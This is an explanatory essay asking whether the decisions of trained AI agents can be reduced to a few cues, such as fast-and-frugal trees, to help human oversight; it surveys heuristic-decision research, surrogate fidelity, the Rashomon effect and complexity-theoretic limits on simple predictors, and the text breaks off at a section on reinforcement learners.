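# Can the decisions of capable learned agents be reduced to a few decisive cues?

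## Cue-based trees and what it means to compress an agent

Some decisions that seem to require a lot of information can be made well with very little. A physician can sort patients with chest pain by checking three facts, and in one hospital's records this method did better than a statistical formula. Psychologists call such facts cues. A cue is any feature of a situation that a decision rule can check, such as whether a patient has chest pain. It is much less clear whether a few cues could also reproduce the decisions of a capable artificial agent that acquired its behaviour through machine learning.

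The answer matters most to whoever has to oversee such an agent. With only the agent, an overseer can test it on the cases somebody thought of. If a short rule makes the same decisions, the overseer can also examine the rule to look for cases the tests missed, or use software to check a safety property for every possible input. If no such rule exists, oversight has to rely on other methods.

### A tree for the coronary care unit

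The standard example of a cue-based rule comes from a rural hospital in Michigan, where physicians sent about 90 percent of patients with severe chest pain to the coronary care unit. Only about a quarter of those patients had a heart attack (Marewski and Gigerenzer, 2012, *Heuristic decision making in medicine*). The unit became overcrowded, costs went up and care got worse. Medical researchers offered physicians a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator to work out the chance that a patient belonged in the unit.

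Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, put the chart on trial by giving residents cards with the probabilities and taking them away again in alternate weeks. The cards made no difference. Use of the unit had already dropped at least six months before the trial, after a talk that explained the instrument, and the residents now did as well as the instrument at its best whether or not they consulted it. Green and Mehr suspected that the talk had taught them which facts to look at, and that they could do without the arithmetic. Their tree puts those facts in order:

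1. Does the electrocardiogram show a change in the ST segment, a particular stretch of the heart's electrical trace? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the chief complaint? If it isn't, the patient gets a regular nursing bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any one of five other risk factors, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, the patient goes to the unit, and otherwise to a regular bed.

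A man whose trace shows the ST change goes to the unit after one check, and nothing else about him can alter that. A woman with chest pain and a normal ST segment needs all three checks. She has none of the five other factors, so she gets a regular bed.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) follows the trial's 89 patients through the tree. The ST check sent 33 of them to the unit, and the chest pain check sent 29 to regular beds. Of the remaining 27, 17 went to the unit and 10 to regular beds. All 15 patients who had heart attacks were among the 50 in the unit, along with 35 who had not had one. Hoffrage and colleagues derived the tree from the same 89 records, so the counts show how well it fits known patients, which is easier than predicting new ones.

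A rule this small is easy to criticise, which is what an overseer wants. For example, the tree assigns a regular bed to a patient without the ST change whose chief complaint is breathlessness, even if all five other risk factors are present. Anyone can find this out in half a minute, without running a test case, and ask a cardiologist whether it is acceptable.

Green and Mehr's rule is a fast-and-frugal tree, a decision tree that checks one cue at a time and can stop with a decision after each cue. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, require that exactly two branches leave every node and that at least one of them end in a decision. Some researchers also require that the cues be few; three is a common default, according to *Active learning with human heuristics* (2024). Hospital researchers still build such trees. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice* (2026)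 presents two for predicting delirium after surgery, and favors trees with fewer cues where candidates performed about equally well.

With *m* yes/no cues, a fast-and-frugal tree has *m* + 1 exits, one at each cue and a second at the last cue. A full tree, which checks every cue in every case, has 2^*m* leaves, one for each combination of answers. With three cues, that means 4 exits compared with 8 leaves, and with twenty, 21 compared with 1,048,576. Gigerenzer (2008), in *Why Heuristics Work*, concludes that full trees become computationally intractable when there are many cues.

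Fast-and-frugal trees are small, but they cannot express most yes/no rules. Three yes/no cues allow 256 such rules, and only 96 of them can be written as fast-and-frugal trees, even counting trees that skip some cues and the two trivial rules that always give the same answer. With four cues, only 1,050 of the 65,536 possible rules can be written this way.

### Take-the-best and tallying

Fast-and-frugal trees sort single cases. For choosing between two options there is a close relative, take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced with the question which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Take-the-best goes through cues from most to least valid and decides on the first one that differs between the options. The validity of a cue is the share of correct answers it gives when it does differ. If no cue differs, the choice is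 a guess. (In the original version there is a step before all this: someone who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one.)

Suppose we want to know which of two cities is larger, and the most valid cue is whether a city has a football team in the top league, followed by whether it has a university, an airport and a trade fair. City A has only the team, while city B has everything else. Take-the-best picks A on the first cue without checking the others. Gigerenzer points out that people compare long numbers the same way. 2,543,001 is larger than 2,498,999 because the second digits are 5 and 4, and the digits after them don't matter.

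Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and gives every cue the same weight. For the two cities the count is one to three, so tallying picks B. Take-the-best reaches the opposite answer from the same facts because no number of later cues can outweigh an earlier one. Phillips and colleagues call rules with this property noncompensatory. Both kinds of rule have performed comparably to much more elaborate models in prediction contests.

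### Learned agents and their policies

A software agent is a program that observes its situation, acts, observes the result and acts again. A learned agent develops its behavior through training, rather than following rules written by programmers. The programmers set up a neural network, which is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure that repeatedly changes those numbers to improve the agent's score on its task. The result is a policy, a function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A chess program's policy maps positions to moves. The policy of an agent that writes software maps the instructions, files and error messages so far to the next command.

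The coronary care tree is also a policy, with eight possible observations and two possible actions, and a person can hold all of it in mind at once. The numbers in a trained network determine the agent's response to every observation too, but nobody can read through them and see which patient would get which bed.

Compressing an agent means finding a shorter description of its policy, usually by building a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the agent's outputs. A fast-and-frugal tree would be among the simplest possible surrogates, and existing algorithms extract larger trees from trained agents. But the question "can a simple rule do what this agent does?" can mean at least three things, and people often use evidence about one in arguments about another.

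### Doing the task, copying the agent, describing it at all

One meaning is accuracy on the task, the share of cases in which a model gives the correct answer, regardless of another model's answer. The coronary care tree was right for 54 of the 89 patients, or 61 percent. A rule that gave everybody a regular bed would have scored 83 percent but missed all 15 heart attacks, which is why medical researchers also count misses and false alarms separately. The studies in which a few cues rival a complex model mostly measure this kind of accuracy. Phillips and colleagues state explicitly that their trees are meant to predict outcomes, and they don't claim that a tree captures the process that generated the data.

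If a short rule is as accurate as the agent and makes no worse errors, it can replace the agent. But if the agent stays in charge, the overseer needs to know how well the rule predicts the agent's decisions, and accuracy doesn't measure that. The overseer needs fidelity, the share of cases in which a surrogate gives the same output as the model it imitates.

The hospital example shows how much fidelity and accuracy can differ. If the physicians had kept to their old habit of sending 90 percent of patients to the unit, they would have sent 80 of these 89. The tree sends 50, so it would have disagreed with the physicians about at least 30 patients, and its fidelity to them could have been at most 66 percent. The tree could still have served its purpose of improving on their decisions, but it would have been a poor account of how they made them. Whenever a surrogate is more accurate than its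 original, the two must disagree in at least as large a share of cases as the gap between their accuracies. Even two yes/no rules that are each right 90 percent of the time can disagree in 20 percent of cases if they err on different ones.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. A surrogate may match an agent almost perfectly on ordinary inputs but poorly on rare ones, and an average over mostly ordinary inputs will hide the poor matches. Because fidelity compares only outputs, even a perfect score does not show that the agent uses anything like the surrogate's cues internally.

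In the third and most abstract sense, an agent is compressible if it has a short description of any kind. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has very low complexity, because one line of code prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. For an agent, the object is the policy. The file of trained numbers and the code that runs it together form one program that produces the policy, so the policy's complexity is at most their combined size.

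The shortest description of an agent may be far smaller than its network. Suppose an agent learned a board game purely by playing against itself. The rules of the game, the training code and the starting value of the random-number generator are then enough to regenerate the agent exactly, provided the hardware repeats its arithmetic exactly. All of that might fit into a few thousand lines, even if the network takes up many gigabytes. But this description is nearly useless to an overseer, because the obvious way to learn from it what the agent does in some position is to repeat the whole training and look. The length of the shortest description is called Kolmogorov complexity, and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute it for every object.

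### "Short" depends on the vocabulary

An overseer wants a short rule in terms that a person or a verification program can work with, and how short it can be depends heavily on those terms. For example, Hoffrage and colleagues note that the last cue in the coronary care tree is a merged one, which counts as present if any of the five other factors is present. Writing out the five separately expands the tree from three cues and 4 exits to seven cues and 8 exits. This is a mild change, because trees can easily represent "any of these" and "all of these". *Hazard-free Decision Trees* (2025) notes that a rule requiring all *n* cues to be present needs a tree of size only *n* + 1, so 21 cues need 22 leaves.

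A majority vote requires most cues to be yes, rather than all of them. For 21 yes/no cues, a tally states the rule in one line: count the yes answers and decide yes if there are at least 11. An exact decision tree for the same rule needs at least 705,432 leaves.

Take an input with exactly 11 yes answers, so that the correct decision is yes. Its path through the tree must check all 11 of those cues. If the path skipped one, switching that cue to no would lead to the same leaf and the same decision, even though the input would now have only 10 yes answers and the correct decision would be no. Any input that reaches the same leaf must match the first on every cue along the path, so it has a yes on the same 11 cues. If it has only 11 yes answers in total, it is the same input. Each input with exactly 11 yes answers therefore needs its own leaf. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 cues out of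 21, so the tree needs at least 352,716 leaves for yes. By the same argument with yes and no exchanged, it needs at least another 352,716 leaves for no, since each leaf gives only one decision.

No tree can have fewer than 705,432 leaves, and a tree that checks the cues in order and stops once it has 11 yeses or 11 noes has exactly that many. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) also starts from the observation that every yes-leaf must fix more than half the cues to yes, but then counts how many inputs one leaf can cover. This gives a much weaker bound of at least 1,024 yes-leaves for 21 cues, which is still more than anyone would want to read.

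Decision trees can represent a tally compactly if they are allowed to vote. A majority vote of twenty-one trees, each using one cue, is equivalent to a tally of twenty-one cues. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees in a Random Forest* (2023) proves that *n* − 2 trees are also enough for *n* cues if each tree can be larger, with sizes that grow roughly as the square of *n*. A single tree has to be huge because it has no way to add up cues. Kolmogorov complexity largely avoids this problem, because any general programming language can define a tally in a line or two.

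Allowing some errors also shrinks the tree but makes it less faithful. A tree that takes the majority of the first 11 cues and ignores the other ten has 924 leaves. It agrees with the full vote in about 77 percent of all possible combinations of answers. If nearly all the cues point the same way in most real cases, it will agree much more often, and its errors will be concentrated in the close votes.

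Majority votes are close to what neural networks are made of. The basic unit of a network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and responds according to the size of the sum. With equal weights and a sharp threshold at half, the unit computes a majority vote, so a single unit with 21 inputs can compute a rule that no readable tree reproduces exactly.

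## The case that a few cues are enough

A majority vote among 21 equal cues is close to the worst case for a short tree, and few of the prediction problems researchers have collected resemble it. On real data about schools, cities and patients, rules that usually stop after one to three cues have predicted new cases about as well as regression and machine learning, and sometimes better. Statisticians have a fairly good idea why.

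### The prediction contests

The first evidence came from tallying, which gives every cue equal weight. An ordinary linear model instead multiplies each cue by an estimated weight and adds up the results. In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others tested what Dawes called improper linear models, whose weights were not optimised. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) recount in *Fast and frugal forecasting* that equal weights predicted outcomes such as students' grades about as well as multiple regression, the standard method for estimating the best weights. Even random weights did, as long as each had the right sign. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that distinguished members of Dawes's audiences called this "impossible". They also point out that the early tests were unfair, because only regression was tested on new cases.

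Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein corrected this imbalance in 1999 with a contest in 20 environments, ten of them from a regression textbook. Every task was a choice between two objects, such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate, given cues like writing scores. Each method learned from one half of the data and predicted the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages, including those for Minimalist, a version of take-the-best that checks the cues in random order.

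| Rule | Cues checked | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known data best, but its accuracy fell nine points when it was used to predict new data. Take-the-best fell only four points and predicted more accurately than regression, using less than a third of the information. Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess this result before presenting it in talks. Nobody guessed that take-the-best would do better, and experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

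The margins are small, though. The method in the bottom row uses only the direction each cue points and checks the cues in random order, yet it is right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Take-the-best checks the cues in order of validity, which adds six percentage points.

Regression is a fairly weak benchmark by machine-learning standards, so later studies compared take-the-best with other methods. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues tested it on the German cities against a neural network, a tree-growing algorithm and two methods that compare new cases with stored ones. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the training set held up to 40 percent of the cities, but did worse with larger training sets. Brighton then noticed that the test set had included the training cities, which rewards memorising. When the test used only new cities, take-the-best did better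 than the other methods at every sample size, and Gigerenzer and Brighton report that an analysis of 20 datasets mostly gave the same result.

Phillips and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of fast-and-frugal trees with other methods, using ten public datasets of 68 to 17,895 cases each. They trained every method on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half and repeated this 100 times. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a method classifies correctly, so a rule that always gives the same answer scores 0.50. The fast-and-frugal trees used at most four cues and averaged 0.83. Two much more complex methods had the same average: regularised logistic regression, which shrinks its weights to avoid fitting noise, and random forests, which combine the predictions of hundreds of trees. CART, a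 standard algorithm for growing ordinary decision trees, averaged 0.80.

Support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two classes of cases, scored 0.86 on the eight datasets they finished, but crashed on the other two. The fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85 on the same eight. The trees used an average of 1.76 cues per case, leaving 87 percent of the available information unused. However, the other methods all ran at their default settings, and tuning might have raised their scores.

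The results on individual datasets are more informative than the average. The trees did best, relative to the other methods, on two datasets where every method scored low. They scored 0.61 and 0.74, and no rival scored above 0.59 and 0.71 respectively. They fell furthest behind on the largest dataset, where the task was to tell whether a room was occupied. Nearly every rival scored 0.99 there and the trees scored 0.96, which means they made about four times as many errors.

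### When the first cue settles the matter

Take-the-best and a linear model often give the same answer, though they seem to be very different rules. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* sorts the reasons into three kinds of structure. Three yes/no cues with weights 5, 4 and 3 are enough to show all of them. An option with the first and third cues but not the second has the profile (1,0,1) and scores 5 + 3 = 8.

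One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. For example, (1,1,0) dominates (1,0,0). A linear model with positive weights always picks the dominant option. So do tallying and take-the-best, regardless of the order in which take-the-best checks the cues.

*Cumulative dominance* is weaker and much more common. Put the cues in order of weight and keep a running total for each option. If one option's total is never behind and at least once ahead, that option cumulatively dominates the other. For (1,0,1) the running totals are 1, 1, 2, and for (0,1,1) they are 0, 1, 2. Neither option dominates in the plain sense, since each has a cue the other lacks. But the linear model prefers the first, by 8 to 7, and would do so with any decreasing weights, because the scores differ by the first weight minus the second. To see why this works in general,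 write *d*₁, *d*₂, *d*₃ for the differences between the two options on each cue. The difference in score is

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*d*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)(*d*₁ + *d*₂) + *w*₃(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃).

Each bracket containing *d* is one option's lead over the other in the running totals. If the weights are positive and decreasing, every factor multiplying a lead is positive, so an option that never trails cannot have the lower weighted score. Take-the-best also chooses that option if it checks the cues in the same order, because an option that never trails must be ahead on the first cue where the two differ.

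A linear model with *noncompensatory weights* agrees with take-the-best on every pair. Each weight must exceed the sum of all the later ones, as in 8, 4, 2, 1, so that the first yes/no cue that differs decides. The weights 5, 4, 3 fail this test because 4 + 3 is more than 5. With these weights, the linear model picks (0,1,1), which scores 7, over (1,0,0), which scores 5, while take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks (1,0,0).

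Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, checked every possible case to see how much this matters. Three cues allow eight profiles and therefore 28 pairs of different profiles. In 19 pairs one option dominates, and in eight more take-the-best agrees with any decreasing weights. The pair above is the only one left, so even with weights as flat as 5, 4, 3, take-the-best makes the same choice as the linear model on 27 of 28 pairs. With four cues and the flattest class of weights, its expected accuracy is still 94 percent.

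Hogarth and Karelaia considered at most five cues. With more cues, the first one that differs between two options agrees less often with the full count, if the weights stay equal. With 20 independent cues of equal weight, each as likely to be yes as no, the two agree on only about 63 percent of random pairs, if coin tosses settle the ties. The figure approaches 50 percent as the number of such cues grows. Phillips and colleagues say fast-and-frugal trees should fail on the same kind of problem, where many cues are each weakly predictive but their sum is highly predictive.

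Whether a few cues are enough therefore depends a good deal on what real environments look like. Şimşek collected 51 datasets on subjects from ecology to sports, each with 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 cues. The study trained a regularised linear model on part of each dataset, then used it to choose between pairs of new objects. It did this once with the original data and once with every numeric cue converted to yes/no by splitting at the median.

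| Median across 51 datasets | Yes/no cues | Original numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance | 54% | 16% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 89% | 62% |
| Pairs where the first differing cue agrees with the linear model | 96% | 85% |

The pair counts for dominance include pairs that tie on every cue. Agreement occurred even though noncompensatory weights, which guarantee it, were rare. On average, only 17 percent of the linear models for a yes/no dataset had them, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1 percent did.

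The agreement figures measure fidelity to the linear model rather than accuracy, which makes them about the most encouraging numbers in this literature for an overseer. But the model is linear, has at most a couple of dozen inputs and is right 74 to 79 percent of the time on average. Agreement was also poor in some cases. In one of the numerical datasets, the first cue agreed with the linear model on only 49 percent of pairs.

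### Less to estimate, less to get wrong

Agreement with a linear model explains how take-the-best can keep up with regression. It can't explain how take-the-best wins. For that, Gigerenzer and Brighton turn to a standard result in statistics, which splits the expected error of any learning method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a method learns from many samples of the same size. Bias is the distance between its average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern, but this also lets it fit the accidents of its particular sample. A rigid method may be systematically wrong, but its predictions change little from sample to sample.

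Goldstein and Gigerenzer illustrate this with New York's daily temperatures. They fitted polynomial curves of different degrees to the 2004 data. A wiggly curve of degree 25 was off by 4.3 degrees Fahrenheit on average, and a smooth one of degree 4 was off by 5.1. When they used the same curves to forecast 2005, the smooth curve was the most accurate, and the forecasts got gradually worse as the degree went up.

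Take-the-best can outpredict its usual rivals only by having lower variance, because they are flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of choices it can produce. It lowers variance mainly by judging each cue separately. A more careful version recomputes the validity of the remaining cues after each one, counting only the pairs that the earlier cues left undecided. This version fits known data better, but on the German cities it predicted worse than take-the-best and about as well as the neural network and the tree-growing algorithms. It had to estimate how cues depend on each other, and there were too few cities to estimate that well.

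Ignoring dependencies between cues doesn't always improve prediction. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory validities, which take-the-best matches perfectly and so has no bias. The version that accounts for dependencies still predicted better there, because its variance was lower.

The full tree is the most flexible method. A physician who used it would look up how many earlier patients had exactly the same symptoms and test results, and how many of those were ill. No method can classify the patients already on record more accurately, but many combinations of symptoms and results occur in only two or three of them or in none, which leaves little or no data for judging a new patient with the same combination. Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) compared the full tree with fast-and-frugal trees on 11 medical datasets in *Integrating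 and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, and the fast-and-frugal trees generally classified new patients more accurately.

A simple rule can be learned from far fewer examples than it takes to estimate a dozen weights. Suppose a cue is right in 70 percent of comparisons, but the learner doesn't know which way it points. After one example, the learner has the direction right with probability 0.7, so the next decision is correct with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If the learner goes by the majority of three examples, this rises to 0.61, and the maximum is 0.70. In *Learning From Small Samples*, Şimşek and Buckmann work this out for cues of every quality and find that a single informative example already brings expected accuracy to at least 83 percent of the maximum.

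They then drew learning curves for 63 real datasets, adding one independent comparison at a time. Tallying was generally the most accurate method early on, which makes sense because it has to learn only the direction of each cue, but the other methods later overtook it. When the methods trained on half of all objects, logistic regression got 74.7 percent right, CART 74.6, take-the-best 74.3, a single cue 73.4 and tallying 72.5.

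The methods rank in the order the theory predicts, and by this point take-the-best no longer leads. But the better methods gain surprisingly little. A single cue, picked from the training data and used for every decision, comes within 1.3 points of logistic regression. Small samples can't fully explain this, because the methods trained on half the data. Something in the problems themselves must keep all the methods close together.

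### Noise leaves many good models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues base their answer on the Rashomon effect, which is that very different models often describe the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman observed this in 2001 and named it after a film in which the witnesses of a crime tell incompatible stories. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains every model whose error is within some tolerance of the best model's, for example one percentage point.

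If the set of good models is large, it probably contains a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions. The idea is to picture models as points, with similar models close together. If every complicated model has a simple one nearby, as every jagged curve has a smoother curve close to it, then any region of good models wide enough to include a complicated model and its surroundings also includes the simple one.

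Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set is so often large. By noise they mean randomness in the outcomes, as when two people with identical records differ in whether they commit another crime. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from case to case.
2. Models therefore do worse on new data than on the data they learned from, and the gap widens.
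3. Analysts notice the gap when they check their models on held-out data, and switch to a simpler class of models, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of all models is close to the best one.

Noise in the recorded outcomes narrows the measured difference in accuracy between models. Suppose a complex model is right in 95 percent of cases and a simple one in 93. If 20 percent of the recorded outcomes are flipped at random, the complex model matches the record in 77 percent of cases and the simple one in 75.8. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, so anyone who ignores differences below 1.5 points would now count the two as equally good. According to figures that Semenova and colleagues cite, between 8 and 38.5 percent of the outcomes in real datasets are recorded wrongly.

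Semenova and colleagues also have evidence for the later steps. In four datasets, the tree depth that worked best in validation fell as they added noise. They support the fourth step with a proof for decision trees, under assumptions, and with measurements on 19 datasets. The third step is a claim about what sensible analysts do, but they complain that many people instead fit a complicated model to noisy data and add an explanation afterwards.

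The newest statement of the argument is *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025). Breiman believed that accurate models generally have to be complex. Rudin replies that he judged simple models by plain linear regression and by CART, which grows a tree one split at a time without searching for the best tree overall. Computers can now find accurate small trees within minutes, and for some datasets can list all the good ones. In Rudin's own work predicting manhole fires in New York from repair tickets and cable records dating back to the 1880s, no complex method improved on logistic regression. With the simpler model, the power company's engineers could also see what was wrong with the data and help fix it.

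Rudin's definition of "simple", however, covers more than models that check three cues in a row. It includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as a scorecard or a model that adds up one curve per cue. Rudin says many noisy problems need more than a linear model, though not much more. A large Rashomon set therefore supports the case for readable models in general, but only sometimes the case for fast-and-frugal trees.

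*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends an easy way to guess whether the set is large: run several very different algorithms on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, a simple model may well match them. Most of the contests described above easily meet this condition.

But this argument is about accuracy, and it doesn't carry over to fidelity. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) states that simplifying an already chosen model generally reduces accuracy, even though fitting a simple model to noisy outcomes does not. The difference arises because a finished model's outputs contain no noise. A simple model from the same Rashomon set may be just as good at the task and still predict the agent's decisions poorly.

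### How much the contests prove

Hogarth and Karelaia raise a problem for anyone who reads the contests as a victory for take-the-best. They devised a deliberately naive rule that chooses an option if it dominates the other and otherwise tosses a coin. They tested it in the 20 environments of the 1999 contest, using at most five cues in each. With half of the pairs used for fitting, the naive rule got about 68 percent of the new pairs right, and take-the-best beat it by only three or four percentage points. They calculated that if the outcomes had followed exactly from the cues, take-the-best would generally have scored above 90 percent and the naive rule around 77.

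In about two-thirds of the pairs, one option dominated or the two had identical profiles, so every sensible rule did equally well. The rules could differ only on the remaining third, where error in the data hid most of the differences. The differences were also small in simulations. With moderate random error, take-the-best was rarely more than five points ahead of the naive rule, and with a lot of error, every rule was close to guessing.

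This undercuts the idea that take-the-best exploits something special in the structure of the world. It does much less to weaken the idea that a few cues are enough, because the naive rule has to check every cue to establish dominance, while take-the-best reaches the same choice at the first cue that differs. The finding mostly shows that sophistication helps little on these tasks, so they would be a poor place to look for capable agents.

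The datasets are also small, and there are fewer of them than it seems. Şimşek's 51 include the 20 from the 1999 contest, and most of the 63 in the learning curves come from those same two collections. Few have more than a few hundred objects. Hogarth and Karelaia remark that ordinary regression becomes a straw man with samples of this size because its weights are so uncertain. In Şimşek's data, regularisation raised the linear model's average accuracy by 1.17 points with numerical cues and by 0.51 with yes/no cues. The tests by Phillips and colleagues are a useful check because they include regularised rivals and one large dataset, on which the trees fell furthest behind.

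Rudin writes that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems and never could. That claim was already too strong in 2025. In January of that year, Hollmann and colleagues published *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, which presented TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. It outperformed tuned ensembles of decision trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. Simple rules used to have the advantage on small samples because flexible methods had nothing to limit their variance. Training on other tables also limits variance, but it doesn't produce a short rule. TabPFN's better average rank doesn't show how many points a good small tree would lose on the noisiest tables, and the loss may be slight, since noise limits every method. But the claim that simple rules win when data are scarce now needs the qualification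 that the rival has not learned from similar problems before.

### The conditions, and which of them fail for a trained agent

The contests and the theory point to four conditions. The claims about one of them, overlap between cues, seem to conflict. Goldstein and Gigerenzer say that overlapping cues favour take-the-best and that cues with little overlap favour tallying. But they also cite an older finding by Einhorn and Hogarth that equal weights, which tallying uses, do well when cues are correlated. The two claims probably concern different comparisons. Correlated cues make regression weights unstable, which helps tallying against regression. They also let one cue stand in for several others, which helps take-the-best against tallying.

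| Condition | A few cues do well when | Agent with abundant data and little noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the first cues count for much more than the later ones | Open |
| Correlation of cues | the cues overlap, so later ones add little | Open |
| Noise | the outcome is hard to predict | Fails |
| Sample size | there are few examples for each cue | Fails |

Einhorn and Hogarth give rough limits for the last two rows when cues are weighted equally. A linear model should explain at most half of the variation in the outcome, and there should be no more than about ten objects per cue. A program that learns chess by playing against itself is far outside both limits, because it can play as many games as its computers allow and chess involves no chance. With that much data, variance shrinks and complexity reduces accuracy very little, but bias remains. A rule that stops at the first cue keeps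 making the same mistakes however many games there are to learn from, while a more flexible method can learn to avoid them.

The cues' weights and correlations are properties of the task, so more data won't change them. If one cue outweighs all the others, the agent will learn that, and a short rule will still copy it well. Low noise doesn't rule out such a rule either. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives the example of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, where the right answer is almost never in doubt and nearly every kind of method does well. Whether the weights are steep also depends on which cues someone has listed, and there is no ready-made list for an agent that sees raw pixels or program text.

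Noise and small samples don't justify relying on a few cues when extracting a rule from an agent's decisions, even if the agent's own task is as noisy as predicting heart attacks. An agent that doesn't randomise gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input, and the overseer can test it on as many cases as the computing budget allows.

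## The case that capable agents must be complex

An overseer who can ask an agent unlimited questions may still find no short rule for its decisions, because there may not be one. Several mathematical results suggest that this could often be true of capable agents. A simple example is parity, a function whose rule fails if even one cue is left out.

### One missing cue

Suppose an agent decides by parity, acting exactly when an odd number of 21 yes/no cues are yes, and all combinations of answers are equally common. A decision tree that checks only 20 of the cues agrees with this agent half the time, no better than a coin flip. The cases that reach each leaf of the tree come in pairs that differ only in the cue left unchecked there. The agent acts in one case of each pair but not the other, while the leaf gives both the same answer, so the tree is wrong about exactly one of them.

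A leaf therefore beats chance only if its path checks all 21 cues, and such a leaf covers only one of the 2,097,152 combinations of cue values. A tree needs about 1.7 million of these leaves to agree with the agent in 90 percent of cases. The majority vote among 21 cues was much easier to approximate, since a tree that looked at 11 of them got about 77 percent right.

A programmer, on the other hand, can compute parity in one line of code, and a tree that can use the cue "is the count odd?" needs only one check. Similarly, when two kings face each other on the same file in a chess pawn endgame, the player who doesn't have to move usually has the advantage if the number of squares between them is odd. Chess players learn this as one cue, called the opposition. A tree that could check only which squares the kings stand on would have to cover the positions case by case.

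Parity is an extreme example, and capable agents may not compute anything like it, so a general argument has to start from capability itself.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

The computer scientist Shane Legg made an argument of this kind about predictors in his 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of zeros and ones and guesses the next symbol. It *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, however much time, memory and data it uses. *K*(*ω*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence *ω*, in bits, and *K*(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor *p*.

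1. Take any predictor *p*. Let the first symbol of *ω* be the opposite of what *p* guesses before it has seen anything. Let the second be the opposite of what *p* guesses after seeing the first, and so on. Then *p* is wrong about every symbol of *ω*.
2. To print *ω*, a program needs only a copy of *p* and a few extra lines that run it and flip each guess. Those lines have some fixed length *c*, whatever the predictor, so *K*(*ω*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*.
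3. Now suppose that *p* learns every sequence of complexity *n* or less. It doesn't learn *ω*, so the complexity of *ω* must be greater than *n*.
4. Together, *n* < *K*(*ω*) ≤ *K*(*p*) + *c*, and therefore *K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

For example, the predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last symbol will repeat. The construction then gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., which is about the simplest sequence after a constant one. A predictor that also learns this sequence needs extra code, and the same construction produces another sequence that defeats it. Random guessing doesn't help, because the sequence can always continue with the symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, which holds the predictor's success rate to about one half.

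The lower bound is nearly tight. Legg builds a predictor that learns every sequence up to complexity *n* by running all programs of length *n* or less side by side and following one that matches the symbols so far. Some of those programs get stuck and never print another symbol, and no general method can tell which. The predictor therefore stores the number of programs that print forever, waits until that many have printed enough symbols, and ignores the rest. Storing this number takes at most *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits. For *n* = 1,000, the simplest predictor that can learn all these sequences therefore has a complexity between 1,000 and about 1,021 bits, give or take fixed constants.

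The theorem also limits what can be proved. Suppose somebody proved, for a large *n*, that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. A short program could then search through proofs until it found one like this, and run the predictor it describes. This program would be just as powerful a predictor, but apart from some fixed code it would contain only the number *n*, which takes roughly log₂ *n* bits. By the theorem, a predictor that powerful needs about *n* bits, so for large *n* no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit lies at a complexity of around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The limit applies to proofs of very general predictive power, and doesn't rule out a proof that a particular agent never takes some forbidden action.

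### All sequences and one environment

Legg extends the conclusion to reinforcement learners, agents that learn from rewards. They have to predict which actions will bring rewards, so very powerful ones must be complex too.

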